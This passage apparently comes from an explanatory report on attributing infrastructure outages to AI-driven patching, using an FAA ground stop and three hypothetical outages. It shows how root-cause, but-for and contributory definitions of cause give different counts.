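Even if investigators obtained every record and agreed on every fact, they could still disagree about how many outages AI-driven patching had caused, because most large failures have several causes. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) attributes the ground stop to a bad installation combined with a flaw in a fiber-optic line. If the network would have kept running had either problem been absent, both were necessary, and it makes little sense to call one 60 percent of the cause and the other 40 percent.

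In three other hypothetical outages, a rushed patch for an AI-found flaw plays a different role each time. In the first, the patch is the root cause. In the second, it triggers a defect that had existed for years. In the third, a power cut starts the failure, and the patch delays the recovery by an hour. Counting only root causes gives one AI-caused outage. Counting every outage that would not have happened that day without the patch gives two, and counting any contribution to the damage gives three.

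The four links require only that a change *helped* cause the outage, which is the middle definition. Microsoft's outage would count under that definition, but not the strictest one, if AI-driven patching had taken enough gateways offline in November to start the cascade, even though the root cause was a defect from July.
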